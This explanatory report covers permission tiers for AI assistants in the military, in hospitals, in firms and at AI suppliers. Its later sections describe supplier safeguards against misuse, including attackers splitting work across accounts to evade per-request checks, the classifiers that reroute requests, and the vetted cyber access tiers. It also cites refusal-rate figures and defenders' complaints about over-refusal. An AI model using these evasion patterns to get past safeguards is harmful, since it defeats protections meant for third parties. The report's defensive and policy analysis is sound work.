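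The rule is confusing because CUI can include both personal and health information. The Department of the Navy's *User's Guide to Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* (2026) tells staff to put a CUI cover sheet inside mailed packages of personal information. *Generative AI at the DoW*, by the law firm Tully Rinckey, gives personal and health data as examples of CUI. A Marine's list of colleagues' home phone numbers is therefore CUI, but the January message bars the Marine from entering it into an assistant approved for CUI.

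This is probably because security and privacy approval are separate. IL5 indicates how well a system protects data of a given sensitivity. A privacy impact assessment examines how a system collects, keeps and shares information about people. According to DVIDS's *GEARS can now include PII and PHI, use caution*, the Army could put personal and health information into GEARS, a system that routes documents for approval, only after officials approved its privacy assessment. *Classification Reminder*, an unofficial guide, applies the same rule to AI tools, saying that users must anonymise personal information, even on an IL5 platform, unless an approved assessment covers it.

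Other government AI systems accept personal information. The Military Health System's *Datacenter Operations Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a health analytics environment that holds medical and contact details of service members and their families. The Coast Guard's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools* (2025) listed three assistants, of which only DHSChat, run by the Department of Homeland Security, accepted personal information. DHSChat was stricter in another respect, since it excluded CUI with special designations, a limit the guide did not list for the other two.

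The Marine Corps rule may have changed since. The Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a guide for Marine administrators, says that a newer authorisation allows 36 categories of personal information, including Social Security numbers, biometrics, home addresses and medical information, but still bars protected health information and classified material. The portal's subject-matter expert supplied the authorisation on 29 November 2026.

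This evidence is useful but doesn't confirm that the rule changed, because the portal describes itself as unofficial and its AI overview page still says that GenAI.mil is not approved for personal information. Military Times reported the Navy's ban as current when ChatGPT Mil launched, so any change to the rule probably came in the autumn. A Marine would be wise to ask for the authorisation itself before uploading anyone's Social Security number.

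The table applies both versions of the rule to four invented documents.

| Document | Within IL5? | Allowed by the January message? | Allowed by the reported new authorisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply plan marked CUI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unit contact list with home phone numbers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clinic record | Yes | No | No |
| Secret patrol route | No | No | No |

The first three documents are all within the platform's ceiling, so their levels do not explain why the answers differ. The permission test must also check for categories of data that the organisation bars at every level.

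The change would make the platform much more useful for personnel work. The 36 categories include names, ranks, job titles and work email addresses, which appear in most military paperwork. Read literally, the January rule would stop a Marine from drafting an award citation that names the recipient. People may ignore a rule that strict, or each office may decide which names count.

The newer rule would be harder to apply to health data, though, because it allows "medical information" but bars "medical records" and "other healthcare data". This distinction presumably follows US health privacy law, which mainly covers healthcare providers and insurers. The rule might allow a personnel form that mentions a knee injury but would bar a clinic's notes on the same injury. Software that looks only for medical words could not reliably tell the two apart.

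The services also disagree about whether staff may use AI tools other than GenAI.mil. Air & Space Forces Magazine described GenAI.mil in February as the only approved AI platform, but under the Marine Corps message, CamoGPT and other systems that meet government requirements remain authorised for their approved purposes. The message is the better guide for Marines because it is their service's own order.

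### Assistants on Secret and higher networks

Much less is public about assistants on classified networks. According to SOAA, CamoGPT can process classified information on SIPRNet but cannot access the web. *Classification Reminder* lists it as the only tool authorised for classified data, but the list covers only a selection of tools. Claude was running on classified networks as part of Maven, a military software system from Palantir, before the dispute with Anthropic.

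On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their AI at IL6 and IL7. The announcement gave no dates. Breaking Defense described the companies' AI as approved for those networks, but DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) said it was unclear whether all eight had full authorisation or were still working towards it. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were still finalising details. An agreement to supply AI at a given level therefore doesn't show that officers can already use it there.

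The Pentagon started with unclassified work because most users are there, and classified and top secret networks will follow, its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in March when Google introduced agents for routine jobs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). The Marine Corps also expects GenAI.mil to reach networks with higher classification levels but has no timetable.

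Starting with unclassified networks also makes sense for security, since a mistake there usually exposes less. But it leaves staff who handle classified files with fewer tools for the same kinds of paperwork. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the expansion was "long overdue" because much of the department's work consists of briefing papers, rigid forms and talking points. She also wanted training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The risk is at least as great on a Secret network, where a confidently stated error may inform a more serious decision.

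### When harmless items add up to a secret

Network separation depends on the military being able to assign each piece of information a classification level in advance. This doesn't always work, because unclassified items can together reveal something classified. Officials call this problem classification by compilation, classification by aggregation or the mosaic effect.

Suppose one unclassified dataset lists the parts in a radio, a second records which parts fail in the heat, and a third shows which units have the radio. An analyst who joins them can work out which units are likely to lose communications in a desert. An adversary would value that information more than any of the three datasets alone.

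In terms of levels, the combination of two documents is at least as sensitive as the more sensitive of them, and sometimes more so:

level(A and B together) ≥ max(level(A), level(B))

An assistant can read only documents within its classification ceiling and still combine them into an answer that exceeds it. Classifying every combination of datasets beforehand is impractical, because ten datasets have 1,013 possible combinations of two or more, and 20 have more than a million.

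The Air Force warned NIPRGPT users in 2025 that combining data could make it more sensitive. The problem has become more pressing as GenAI.mil gains access to live data. *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* (Olness, 2026), a Defense Logistics Agency presentation, describes a link between GenAI.mil and the War Data Platform, which gathers logistics, finance, personnel and readiness data from across the department. Olness warns that cross-referencing unclassified technical standards with unclassified deployment data can quickly produce classified information.

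The presentation is an imperfect source. It mixes current features with "visionary" ones, and a backup slide shows the AI prompt that Olness used to start it. Its markings conflict: the first page is marked "CUI", but every slide carries a statement approving public release, "pending". Neither Olness nor the Air Force reports a case in which an assistant created classified information this way, so how often it happens is unknown. But the mechanism is simple, and the Air Force had described it a year earlier.

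Staff could always combine documents by hand, but the work was slow because they had to find each dataset, get access to it and match the records. At any stage, a colleague might have asked why they wanted the data. An AI assistant can combine the same material in response to one sentence. A user who only wants to choose a supplier may not notice what else the answer reveals. If the user builds an agent to repeat the query, it will combine the same data every time it runs.

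Access permissions do not solve this. Olness says that GenAI.mil inherits each user's rights on the War Data Platform, so it cannot query datasets the user is not allowed to see. That prevents one kind of downstream violation, but the analyst in the radio example is allowed to see all three datasets. Olness's only safeguard against aggregation is a warning to use "extreme caution" when combining datasets in one prompt.

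This is hard for the user, who has to judge how sensitive an answer will be before seeing it and may not know why the military classifies certain combinations of information. A check on the finished answer would help, but by then the assistant would already have written potentially classified material on an unclassified network, and removing it is difficult. Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force brigadier general who directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that once people put information into a system not designed for it, "it's not like you can back away and wipe it clean".

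## How do hospitals decide who may use AI with patient records?

Hospitals decide mainly by whether they have approved an AI tool for patient records and whether the user needs the record for a permitted purpose. Ranking information by secrecy, as militaries do, would help little because almost everything useful in a hospital's files concerns an identifiable patient. For example, a nurse may need a blood test result, a clinic list and a discharge letter within ten minutes, all of them confidential.

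The care relationship matters more than seniority or the sensitivity of the chart. A surgeon may read the chart of the patient she is about to operate on but not the chart of her neighbour on another ward, although both charts are equally sensitive and her seniority is the same. Under the permission test, the tool's ceiling determines whether an assistant may handle patient records at all, and the user's purpose then largely determines which records it may handle for that user.

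Hospitals also have to ask whether an assistant's answers are good enough to use in treating patients. The permission test doesn't cover this, and a tool that keeps data secure can still get a dose wrong.

### What US law requires

The main US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the Privacy Rule under this law in 2000 and revised the rule in 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026). The rule covers protected health information. Broadly, this is information held by a healthcare provider, an insurer or one of their contractors, which identifies a patient and concerns their health, care or payment for care. Both an X-ray and the invoice for it count.

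A supplier whose services to a hospital involve access to patient information is a business associate, and the two must generally sign a contract, as HHS's *Business Associate Contracts* (2013) explains. Subcontractors are included, so if an AI assistant's developer stores prompts on another company's cloud, the cloud company is usually a business associate too. HHS's *Has the Secretary exceeded the HIPAA statutory authority* (2002) says that HHS has the authority to require a written contract as a condition of disclosure. When a doctor pastes a patient's notes into a free chatbot account, the hospital has no such contract with the supplier. Public AI tools therefore may not be used with patient records, however secure they are.

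HHS's civil rights office, which enforces HIPAA, named the exposure of patient information without this contract as a key risk of AI, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026). The office's director said that HIPAA's Security Rule should apply to AI as it does to any other technology. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has postponed an update of that rule from May 2026 to July 2027. For now, hospitals are therefore applying security requirements that predate these assistants.

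The contract determines which suppliers may receive records, and the minimum-necessary standard limits how much of a record each person should get. Hospitals must take reasonable steps to use, disclose or request only the information needed for the purpose, according to HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*. The standard doesn't apply when a healthcare provider requests or receives records for treatment, so a hospital need not trim the file it sends to a specialist.

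This exemption covers disclosures and requests but not the use of records inside a hospital. For internal use, the hospital must identify in its policies which classes of staff need which categories of information, and on what conditions. It may give doctors, nurses and others involved in treatment access to the whole record as needed, but its policies must include an explicit statement of this and a justification. This helps anyone configuring an AI assistant, because the hospital should already have a written account of who may see what.

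Hospitals can also take data outside the Privacy Rule by de-identifying it. One method is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, full dates and most addresses. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. The other method is to have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. A note that leaves out the patient's name but says they were admitted on 3 March is still protected, so a doctor may not paste it into a public AI tool. Free text is especially hard to clean, because a phrase such as "the mayor's wife" can identify someone without containing a name or a number.

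HHS published changes to the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026, and they take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditor, GAO. Hospitals then have 180 days to comply, plus extra time to amend some supplier contracts, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026). HHS wants to remove obstacles to sharing records for coordinated care, so a hospital that builds its current limits into an AI assistant will have to check them again by July 2027.

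### Three people ask about one patient

Suppose a hospital admits a patient, Mrs Hale, with a broken hip. Her record also contains old notes about depression. The hospital has a managed AI tool whose supplier has signed the required contract. A ward nurse, a billing clerk and a researcher all ask the tool about her.

| User | Request | Permitted? | What the assistant may draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
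| Nurse on her ward | Current medicines and allergies | Yes | The whole record, if hospital policy gives ward nurses that access |
| Billing clerk | Procedures and dates for the hip claim | Yes | Billing data and any notes that the claim requires |
| Billing clerk | Summary of her depression | No | Nothing, because the hip claim does not need it |
| Researcher with review-board papers | Her kidney test results | Yes, if the study covers them | The results that the study needs |
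| Researcher without approval | Her kidney test results | No | Nothing that identifies her |

All five requests concern the same patient and the same tool, so neither the sensitivity level nor the ceiling explains the different answers. The clerk's two requests differ only in purpose.

HHS lets a hospital rely on a researcher's request as the minimum necessary if the researcher has documents from a review board and the reliance is reasonable. The hospital can still decide that the study needs less data. De-identified data would help with a question about a thousand hip patients, but the researcher couldn't use it to look up Mrs Hale because it has no names.

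A nurse's access is the hardest to limit. If she moves to another ward and looks up a former patient out of curiosity, her role hasn't changed, but she no longer has a good reason to see the record. A hospital could limit access to the ward's assigned staff, but that would lock out on-call doctors and nurses borrowed from other wards. Hospitals often leave clinical access broad and check the logs afterwards. An AI assistant makes this riskier, because a nurse who could once browse a few charts in a break might now search the whole ward's records with one question.

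### How an assistant inside the record takes on a clinician's access

An ambient scribe is an AI tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* treats integration with the electronic patient record as essential, partly because copying and pasting between separate programs can introduce errors or put a note in the wrong chart. Some scribes also use information from the record, suggest clinical codes, and draft referral letters.

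A common technical standard called SMART on FHIR can let an AI scribe use a clinician's existing access. A doctor logs in to the record system, opens a patient's chart and starts the scribe from there. The record system gives the scribe a token, a temporary digital pass that specifies which kinds of data it may read or write. The scribe sends the token with each request, and the record system checks it before releasing any information. The language model then drafts a note from the conversation and the released information, and the doctor corrects and approves the note before it enters the chart.

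The pass can cover one patient or everything the doctor may open. One patient is normally enough for a scribe. A pass with the doctor's full access would let an assistant answer questions about a whole clinic, but it would also include every excess permission the doctor has. As with office assistants, inherited permissions don't establish whether the doctor has a good reason to open a record.

Access rules also have to allow for emergencies. Many record systems restrict certain charts, such as those of the hospital's own staff, but let a clinician open one by giving a reason. Clinicians call this "breaking the glass." The system logs the access, and the hospital can review it later. HIPAA's Security Rule requires a procedure for obtaining necessary records in an emergency, but not this particular design.

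An AI assistant that relies on the previous night's copy of the permissions may leave out a restricted chart even after a clinician has used an override to open it. The clinician may then take a missing allergy to mean the patient has none. An assistant that runs under an account that can read everything may reveal the chart to someone who never gave a reason for seeing it, and the log may show only the assistant's account. A safer design would extend the override to the assistant for that clinician and that patient only, end it when the clinician's own access ends, and log both the clinician and the assistant. There is little public evidence on whether assistants do this, so a hospital should test an assistant on dummy charts before relying on it.

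### England lets the patient refuse the tool

In England, each health organisation approves its own AI scribes, and patients can refuse to have one used. NHS England published privacy guidance on scribes in 2026 with input from the data protection regulator and the National Data Guardian, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). In the guidance, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, NHS England tells staff to use only products that their organisation has approved. It suggests involving several people in the choice, including the data protection officer and the Caldicott Guardian, a senior person responsible for protecting patients' confidentiality.

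A clinician does not need explicit consent to use an AI scribe for a patient's own care, because the law treats consent as implied, but must tell the patient about it at the start of the session. If the patient formally objects under data protection law, the organisation can override the objection on compelling grounds. Under the common-law duty of confidentiality, which is stricter, the clinician may not use the tool once the patient says they do not want it. The patient can therefore refuse the tool, whereas the government and military schemes described earlier leave that decision to the organisation that holds the file.

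Permission also depends on how the data will be used. Implied consent covers individual care, but NHS England notes that research and the training of AI products have different requirements. Organisations should make sure that suppliers use patient data only for the individual's care. For example, permission to draft a patient's letter from a recording does not give the supplier the right to train a model on that recording.

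The adoption guidance requires clinical approval in addition to a data protection assessment. The organisation must appoint a Clinical Safety Officer and complete a safety case and a log of hazards, such as missing or incorrect information. The supplier must complete its own safety documents. These requirements also apply to pilots, which may last up to four months.

NHS England also keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves. NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their evidence is complete and endorses none of them, so a place on the registry is only a starting point for local approval. Similarly, the US Army did not have to accept NIPRGPT because it had an IL5 authorisation. NHS England says templates for the clinical safety and data protection assessments are due during 2026 and 2027.

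### A tool can be safe for the data and unsafe for the decision

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national hospital system through its Veterans Health Administration (VHA), approved chat tools for patient data but did not give them a comparable approval for clinical use. The department's inspector general (VA OIG) warned of a potential risk to patient safety in a January memo, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and followed with the full audit in June, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

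The VA lets staff use two general-purpose assistants with patient information: VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. It is also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes. The table compares the auditors' findings on these tools from early 2026 with the English guidance on scribes.

| | VA GPT and Copilot Chat | VA's Ambient AI Scribe | Scribes in England |
|---|---|---|---|
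| May handle identifiable patient information? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the organisation has approved the product |
| Who may use it? | VA staff | Clinicians in the pilot | Health and care professionals |
| Clinical safety checks before use? | None specific to clinical use | Yes, including testing and an impact assessment | Yes, including a safety case and hazard log |
| Does the note show that AI helped write it? | No standard label | No standard label | NHS England recommends a label |

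These choices differ sharply from those of other organisations. The Marine Corps barred protected health information from GenAI.mil, and Australia's Department of Finance limits Copilot Chat to routine, non-sensitive information. The VA's Copilot Chat had no web search when the auditors examined it, but VHA has since reported switching web search on. Because web search can send words from a prompt to Bing, the change calls for reassessing privacy as well as accuracy.

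The clinical disagreement is over what counts as "high-impact". Under White House rules, a federal agency's use of AI is high-impact if the output serves as "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on matters such as health and safety. For such uses, agencies must test the tool before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its users and provide extra human oversight, among other safeguards. The VA classed Ambient AI Scribe as high-impact, but not the chat tools.

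VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasised the responsibility of each user. One described the approach as pushing risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". The White House rules gave them some support because they direct agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. VA OIG rejected the comparison to search engines because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chat tool writes new content, such as a draft entry for a patient's chart.

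The auditors have the better argument, because the VA had already decided that drafting clinical notes was high-impact when an AI scribe did it. Two VHA employees had built an app where colleagues could share prompts for the chat tools. Of the 135 prompts in it, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising care. These prompts show that staff were using general chat tools for much the same job as the scribe. They don't show how often, because they are only the prompts staff chose to share, and the VA had no means of measuring such use.

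The VA did not centrally evaluate the prompts or the tools' output. To indicate the possible risk, the auditors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes by Asgari and colleagues, who found hallucinations (false content that a model presents as fact) in 1.5% of sentences. They judged 44% of these hallucinations to be major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. About 0.7% of sentences therefore contained a major hallucination. At that rate, a clinician reviewing 20-sentence notes would encounter one about every eight notes. The notes also left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences, and 17% of those omissions were major. Error rates depend heavily on the prompt, so these figures can't be used as estimates for the VA's tools.

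The auditors searched the VA's incident reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI errors and staff had no way to identify which records AI had helped to write. A patient safety manager might record a wrong medicine without knowing that the mistake began in an AI summary. The label that NHS England recommends would make such errors easier to trace, although someone would still have to notice them.

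VHA accepted two of the inspector general's recommendations and a third "in principle". By April 2027 it plans to set requirements for clinical use of general chat tools, including performance assessments before deployment, continuing monitoring, and penalties for inappropriate use. Its patient safety centre also plans to add an AI category to the reporting system.

### Giving a tool a second ceiling

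A hospital can build the clinical question into its tiers by giving each tool two ceilings. The first is the familiar limit on data sensitivity. The second applies to the task:

clinical risk(task) ≤ clinical ceiling(tool)

An assistant approved for patient data but only for low-risk tasks could reformat a clinic list with patients' names on it, but not summarise a patient's medicines for a doctor about to prescribe, even though the summary might contain less personal information than the list. This approach would also address the VA leaders' reasonable concern about bureaucracy, since staff could keep using a chat tool for routine paperwork without putting every use through the scribe's tests.

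The second ceiling is harder to enforce, because a user can change the task by typing a sentence. NHS England warns that users may unintentionally push a scribe beyond its intended purpose, for example by prompting it to suggest a diagnosis. Its guidance also treats functions within a scribe differently, even though the patient's words are equally private in each. A product that only produces a transcript, which a qualified user can easily check, is probably not a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the conversation probably is.

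Privacy and clinical safety can also conflict. Deleting a recording once the clinician has approved the note protects the patient, and NHS England's sample wording for clinicians includes a promise to do this. But without the recording, nobody can later tell whether the scribe misheard "fifteen" as "fifty" or the doctor misspoke. Morgan Lewis adds that deleting the underlying data may raise questions about an organisation's duty to preserve evidence for lawsuits. NHS England allows organisations to keep recordings longer if they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. A hospital could keep a small sample for that purpose, tell the patients concerned, and delete the rest.

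## How do firms and AI suppliers set tiers?

Firms mostly match each level of data to the kind of contract they have with an AI supplier, and reserve some tools for particular jobs. A common scheme has four levels. Staff may put public data into a consumer tool and internal data into a business edition. Confidential data may go only into a business edition that the firm has reviewed for that purpose. Restricted data, such as passwords or details of an unannounced merger, may go only into a privately hosted tool, which runs on computers the firm controls, or into no AI tool at all.

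AI suppliers now also set tiers, but for a different reason. They withhold abilities such as writing software that breaks into computers from customers they have not vetted.

### A software company's list

GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, publishes much of its staff handbook, including the AI rules for its support team. Its *Using AI in Support* classifies customers' personal details, login credentials and ticket attachments as Red, and internal documents and anonymised examples as Orange. Its *AI tool selection* sets the most sensitive category of data that each tool may handle.

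| AI tool | Ceiling | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab Duo, the company's own assistant | Red | Support work, including customer data |
| Claude, Gemini, Slack AI, NotebookLM | Orange | General work |
| Gemini through a programming connection | Orange | Custom tools, after legal and security review |
| Gong, which records sales calls | Orange | Sales only; no HR or legal meetings |
| Metaview, which transcribes job interviews | Orange | Recruiting, with the candidate's consent |
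| ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, GitHub Copilot | None | Competitive research, under narrow exceptions |

GitLab allows both Gong and Claude to handle data up to Orange, but a manager may not use Gong to record a disciplinary meeting, even if nothing said there is above that level. Data sensitivity doesn't obviously explain the ban on ChatGPT either, because OpenAI promises not to train on business customers' data by default, much as Anthropic does. GitLab competes with GitHub Copilot and may have commercial reasons for keeping its staff on Duo.

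The list is also inconsistent about Glean, a search tool. GitLab marks Glean as safe for customer data and recommends it for summarising support tickets. But it also gives Glean a ceiling of Orange, so a support engineer who follows the recommendation may exceed that ceiling.

Ceilings get harder to apply when staff connect several tools. GitLab's *Handling data as a Support Engineer* describes a workflow that copies customers' complaints from the ticket system, passes them through the automation service Zapier and posts them in Slack. The ticket system holds Red data, Slack's ceiling is Orange, and Zapier's is Yellow, which is lower still. Data can safely travel only as high as the weakest link allows:

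ceiling(chain) = min(ceiling of each tool in the chain)

The workflow therefore breaks the rules at Zapier, even if nobody opens the data there. GitLab applies the same logic to an agent that investigates customers' log files. The agent may handle Red data locally, but its connection to Glean may carry only Orange data.

These limits slow support staff down. Before asking Claude about a customer's problem, they have to remove any Red data, and they must treat data as Red if they are unsure.

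### Law firms and banks

Much of a law firm's confidential information belongs to its clients, so they have a say in how it is used. *Use Of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools*, a notice from the English law firm Hodge Jones & Allen, says staff must complete training before they use AI on a client's matter. The firm also asks clients not to upload its advice to consumer AI tools, because doing so may waive privilege, which protects legal advice from disclosure to an opponent.

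The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, offers a sample policy for a fictional firm, ACME. ACME does not use consumer tools such as free or personal ChatGPT. It gives clients a current list of its AI tools and lets them opt out of some processing, even of de-identified information. In some circumstances, ACME must first obtain a client's informed written consent. A lawyer with two nearly identical leases might therefore be allowed to use the AI assistant on one but have to review the other by hand.

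Law firms and banks must also keep some of their own teams apart. Suppose two teams at a bank advise rival bidders for the same factory. Both teams' files are confidential and the bankers have the same job titles, but neither team may see the other's bid. A tier based only on data level and job title would let an assistant search both sets of files. The bank has to add a barrier for each deal and apply it to both the assistant's search and its memory.

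One person told American Banker that most banks had quickly decided against putting proprietary or customer information into the public version of ChatGPT. FS-ISAC's *Framework of an Acceptable Use Policy for External Generative AI* (2023), a model policy from the financial industry's body for sharing security information, offers options from permissive to stringent. It bars staff from sharing internal intellectual property or personal information, but a footnote lets firms adjust this rule if a contract gives the firm the keys to its data vault.

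The leak that led to Samsung's ban that year shows why approval of a tool needs to include a limit on how sensitive the data entered into it can be. The leak came only 20 days after the company approved ChatGPT, according to *How Banks Are Securing Employee AI Usage Without Blocking Productivity*, a blog post by the security vendor Polygraf AI.

### Which contract promises raise a ceiling?

OpenAI's terms differ considerably between editions. The last column covers firms whose software uses OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API).

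| | Personal (Free, Plus, Pro) | Business | Enterprise | API with zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does OpenAI train on content by default? | Yes, unless the user opts out | No | No | No |
| How long does OpenAI keep content? | Until the user deletes it, then usually up to 30 days | By default, until the user deletes it | The same, unless the owner sets a limit of at least 90 days | Only while processing the request |

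Paid personal plans do not come with business terms. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, Plus and Pro fall under the same training rules as the free plan, and opting out protects only new conversations. Among the business editions, OpenAI lists control over data retention only for Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu. Even Enterprise owners cannot set a retention period shorter than 90 days.

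For internal data, the minimum is usually a promise from the supplier not to train on it, but the supplier may still keep a copy that its staff, a court or a thief could obtain. For restricted data, a firm may also need zero retention, as Oregon does for Level 3 data. OpenAI offers this to eligible API customers, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

Ordinary encryption does much less to raise the limit on how sensitive a tool's data can be. It protects data from outsiders, but the supplier still has to decrypt a prompt to answer it. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* also describes an option for customers to control their own encryption keys, which gives them more power over stored copies.

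According to Slack's app directory, eligible ChatGPT customers can have the model run exclusively in a supported region. This may satisfy a law about where data goes, but it doesn't determine who may read the data or how long the supplier keeps it. Slack also warns that it has no health-privacy contract with the makers of third-party apps, so a hospital with a suitable OpenAI contract can't assume that it may send patient notes to ChatGPT through Slack.

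Administrator logs, which Google provides for Workspace accounts, help a firm trace a leak afterward. They help justify allowing more sensitive data, but are a weak reason on their own. Government editions can be used with more sensitive data mainly because someone other than the supplier has checked them. The accreditation of ChatGPT Mil, for example, is stronger evidence than a similar promise in a supplier's terms.

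### When a better model has a lower ceiling

A change in data retention can lead a firm to restrict a tool even when the supplier's promise about training stays the same. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, and required all traffic to be kept for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds. It promised not to train on the data and to log all human access to it. The next day The Verge reported that Microsoft was limiting its own employees' use of the model because of the new rule, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). The Free Press Journal noted that Microsoft was still selling the model to customers.

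Anthropic wants the records because an attacker can split a job into many innocent-looking requests across several accounts. A system that checks each request and then discards it would miss the pattern. The rule also affects work unrelated to hacking. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, customers generally cannot keep zero retention in a workspace where these models are available, though some have a temporary exemption. A bank might therefore let staff use an older Claude model on client files but bar the more capable one.

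Regulated firms told Anthropic that retention was difficult for them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise the company announced in September. Customers may store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software looks for signs of misuse and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. The firms wanted this partly because they have strict rules about who may read privileged legal material and other non-public information. For example, a barrier between two deal teams would be of limited use if an outside reviewer could read both teams' prompts.

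Anthropic charges nothing for the extra control that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards gives customers, but their cloud provider bills them for storage. Customers must also staff the queue of alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. In November, Anthropic was still describing the service as a future option.

OpenAI kept zero retention for its advanced models and is testing another way to spot patterns. Its system would send the company a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). If either design works well, firms will have less need to choose between a strong model and a strict retention rule.

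### Suppliers decide who gets dangerous abilities

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, to members of a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Members included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, along with roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Fortune (2026). By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

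Fable 5 gave everyone access to most of the abilities of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The two share an underlying model, but separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. At launch, if a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the classifiers would also catch some harmless requests.

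That average is a poor guide for the people most affected. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* advises against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development. The classifiers also check files, search results and connected data, so an employee may trigger a model switch by asking for a summary of someone else's security report. Anthropic charges for some biology requests that it blocks before the model answers, and says that charging for them disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

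Security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Malware analysis, incident response | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | The same for critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
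| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part |

Individuals show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Testing firms that apply for Red Team Access need evidence such as a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence must have been in business for at least a year, so a skilled new team may have to wait.

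OpenAI has a similar scheme. In April 2025 it was already checking the identity of organisations that used its API, but an analyst told IT Brew (2025) that the check did not verify individual users. In August 2026 it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work such as developing attacks. The announcement, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), includes an internal test of how often models fulfil advanced hacking requests:

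- GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5%.
- The same model with Blue access completed 2.0%.
- GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%.

In a test that OpenAI designed, Blue access made almost no difference to the riskiest requests, although it removes other blocks on routine defensive work. The test measures whether a model helps with a request, not how well it hacks.

The gap has since widened for people who work alone. As of late November, OpenAI reduces refusals on its newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, only for users with Red access, which individuals can't apply for. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had already met high refusal rates across the leading models. Both suppliers require stronger account security from vetted users, but an attacker with a stolen account might still get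 through. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect vetting to prevent all misuse.

Even a customer with approval can lose access suddenly. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in its coding assistant on 12 June, three days after adding it, when Anthropic withdrew the model. Developers could use older Claude models in the meantime. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval, and that export controls have been lifted.

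### Guarding information and guarding abilities

An employer's tiers mostly protect information, whereas these supplier tiers protect other people from what a user might do with the model. Suppose a security tester asks for a working attack on open-source software. The request contains no secrets, so the employer's data rules allow it, but the supplier may refuse. The employer's rules forbid a payroll officer from pasting the salary file into a personal chatbot account, but the supplier's classifiers aren't designed to block this. For models with restricted abilities, the permission test needs a fourth condition: the supplier must allow this user the ability that the task requires.

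The employer then has to decide which staff get the access the supplier has approved. OpenAI tells customers to leave Daybreak off by default and turn it on only for the right roles. Anthropic lets large customers assign access by role and recommends giving it only to people whose jobs include some security work. But on its smaller Team plan, approval covers every user, including those who do no security work.

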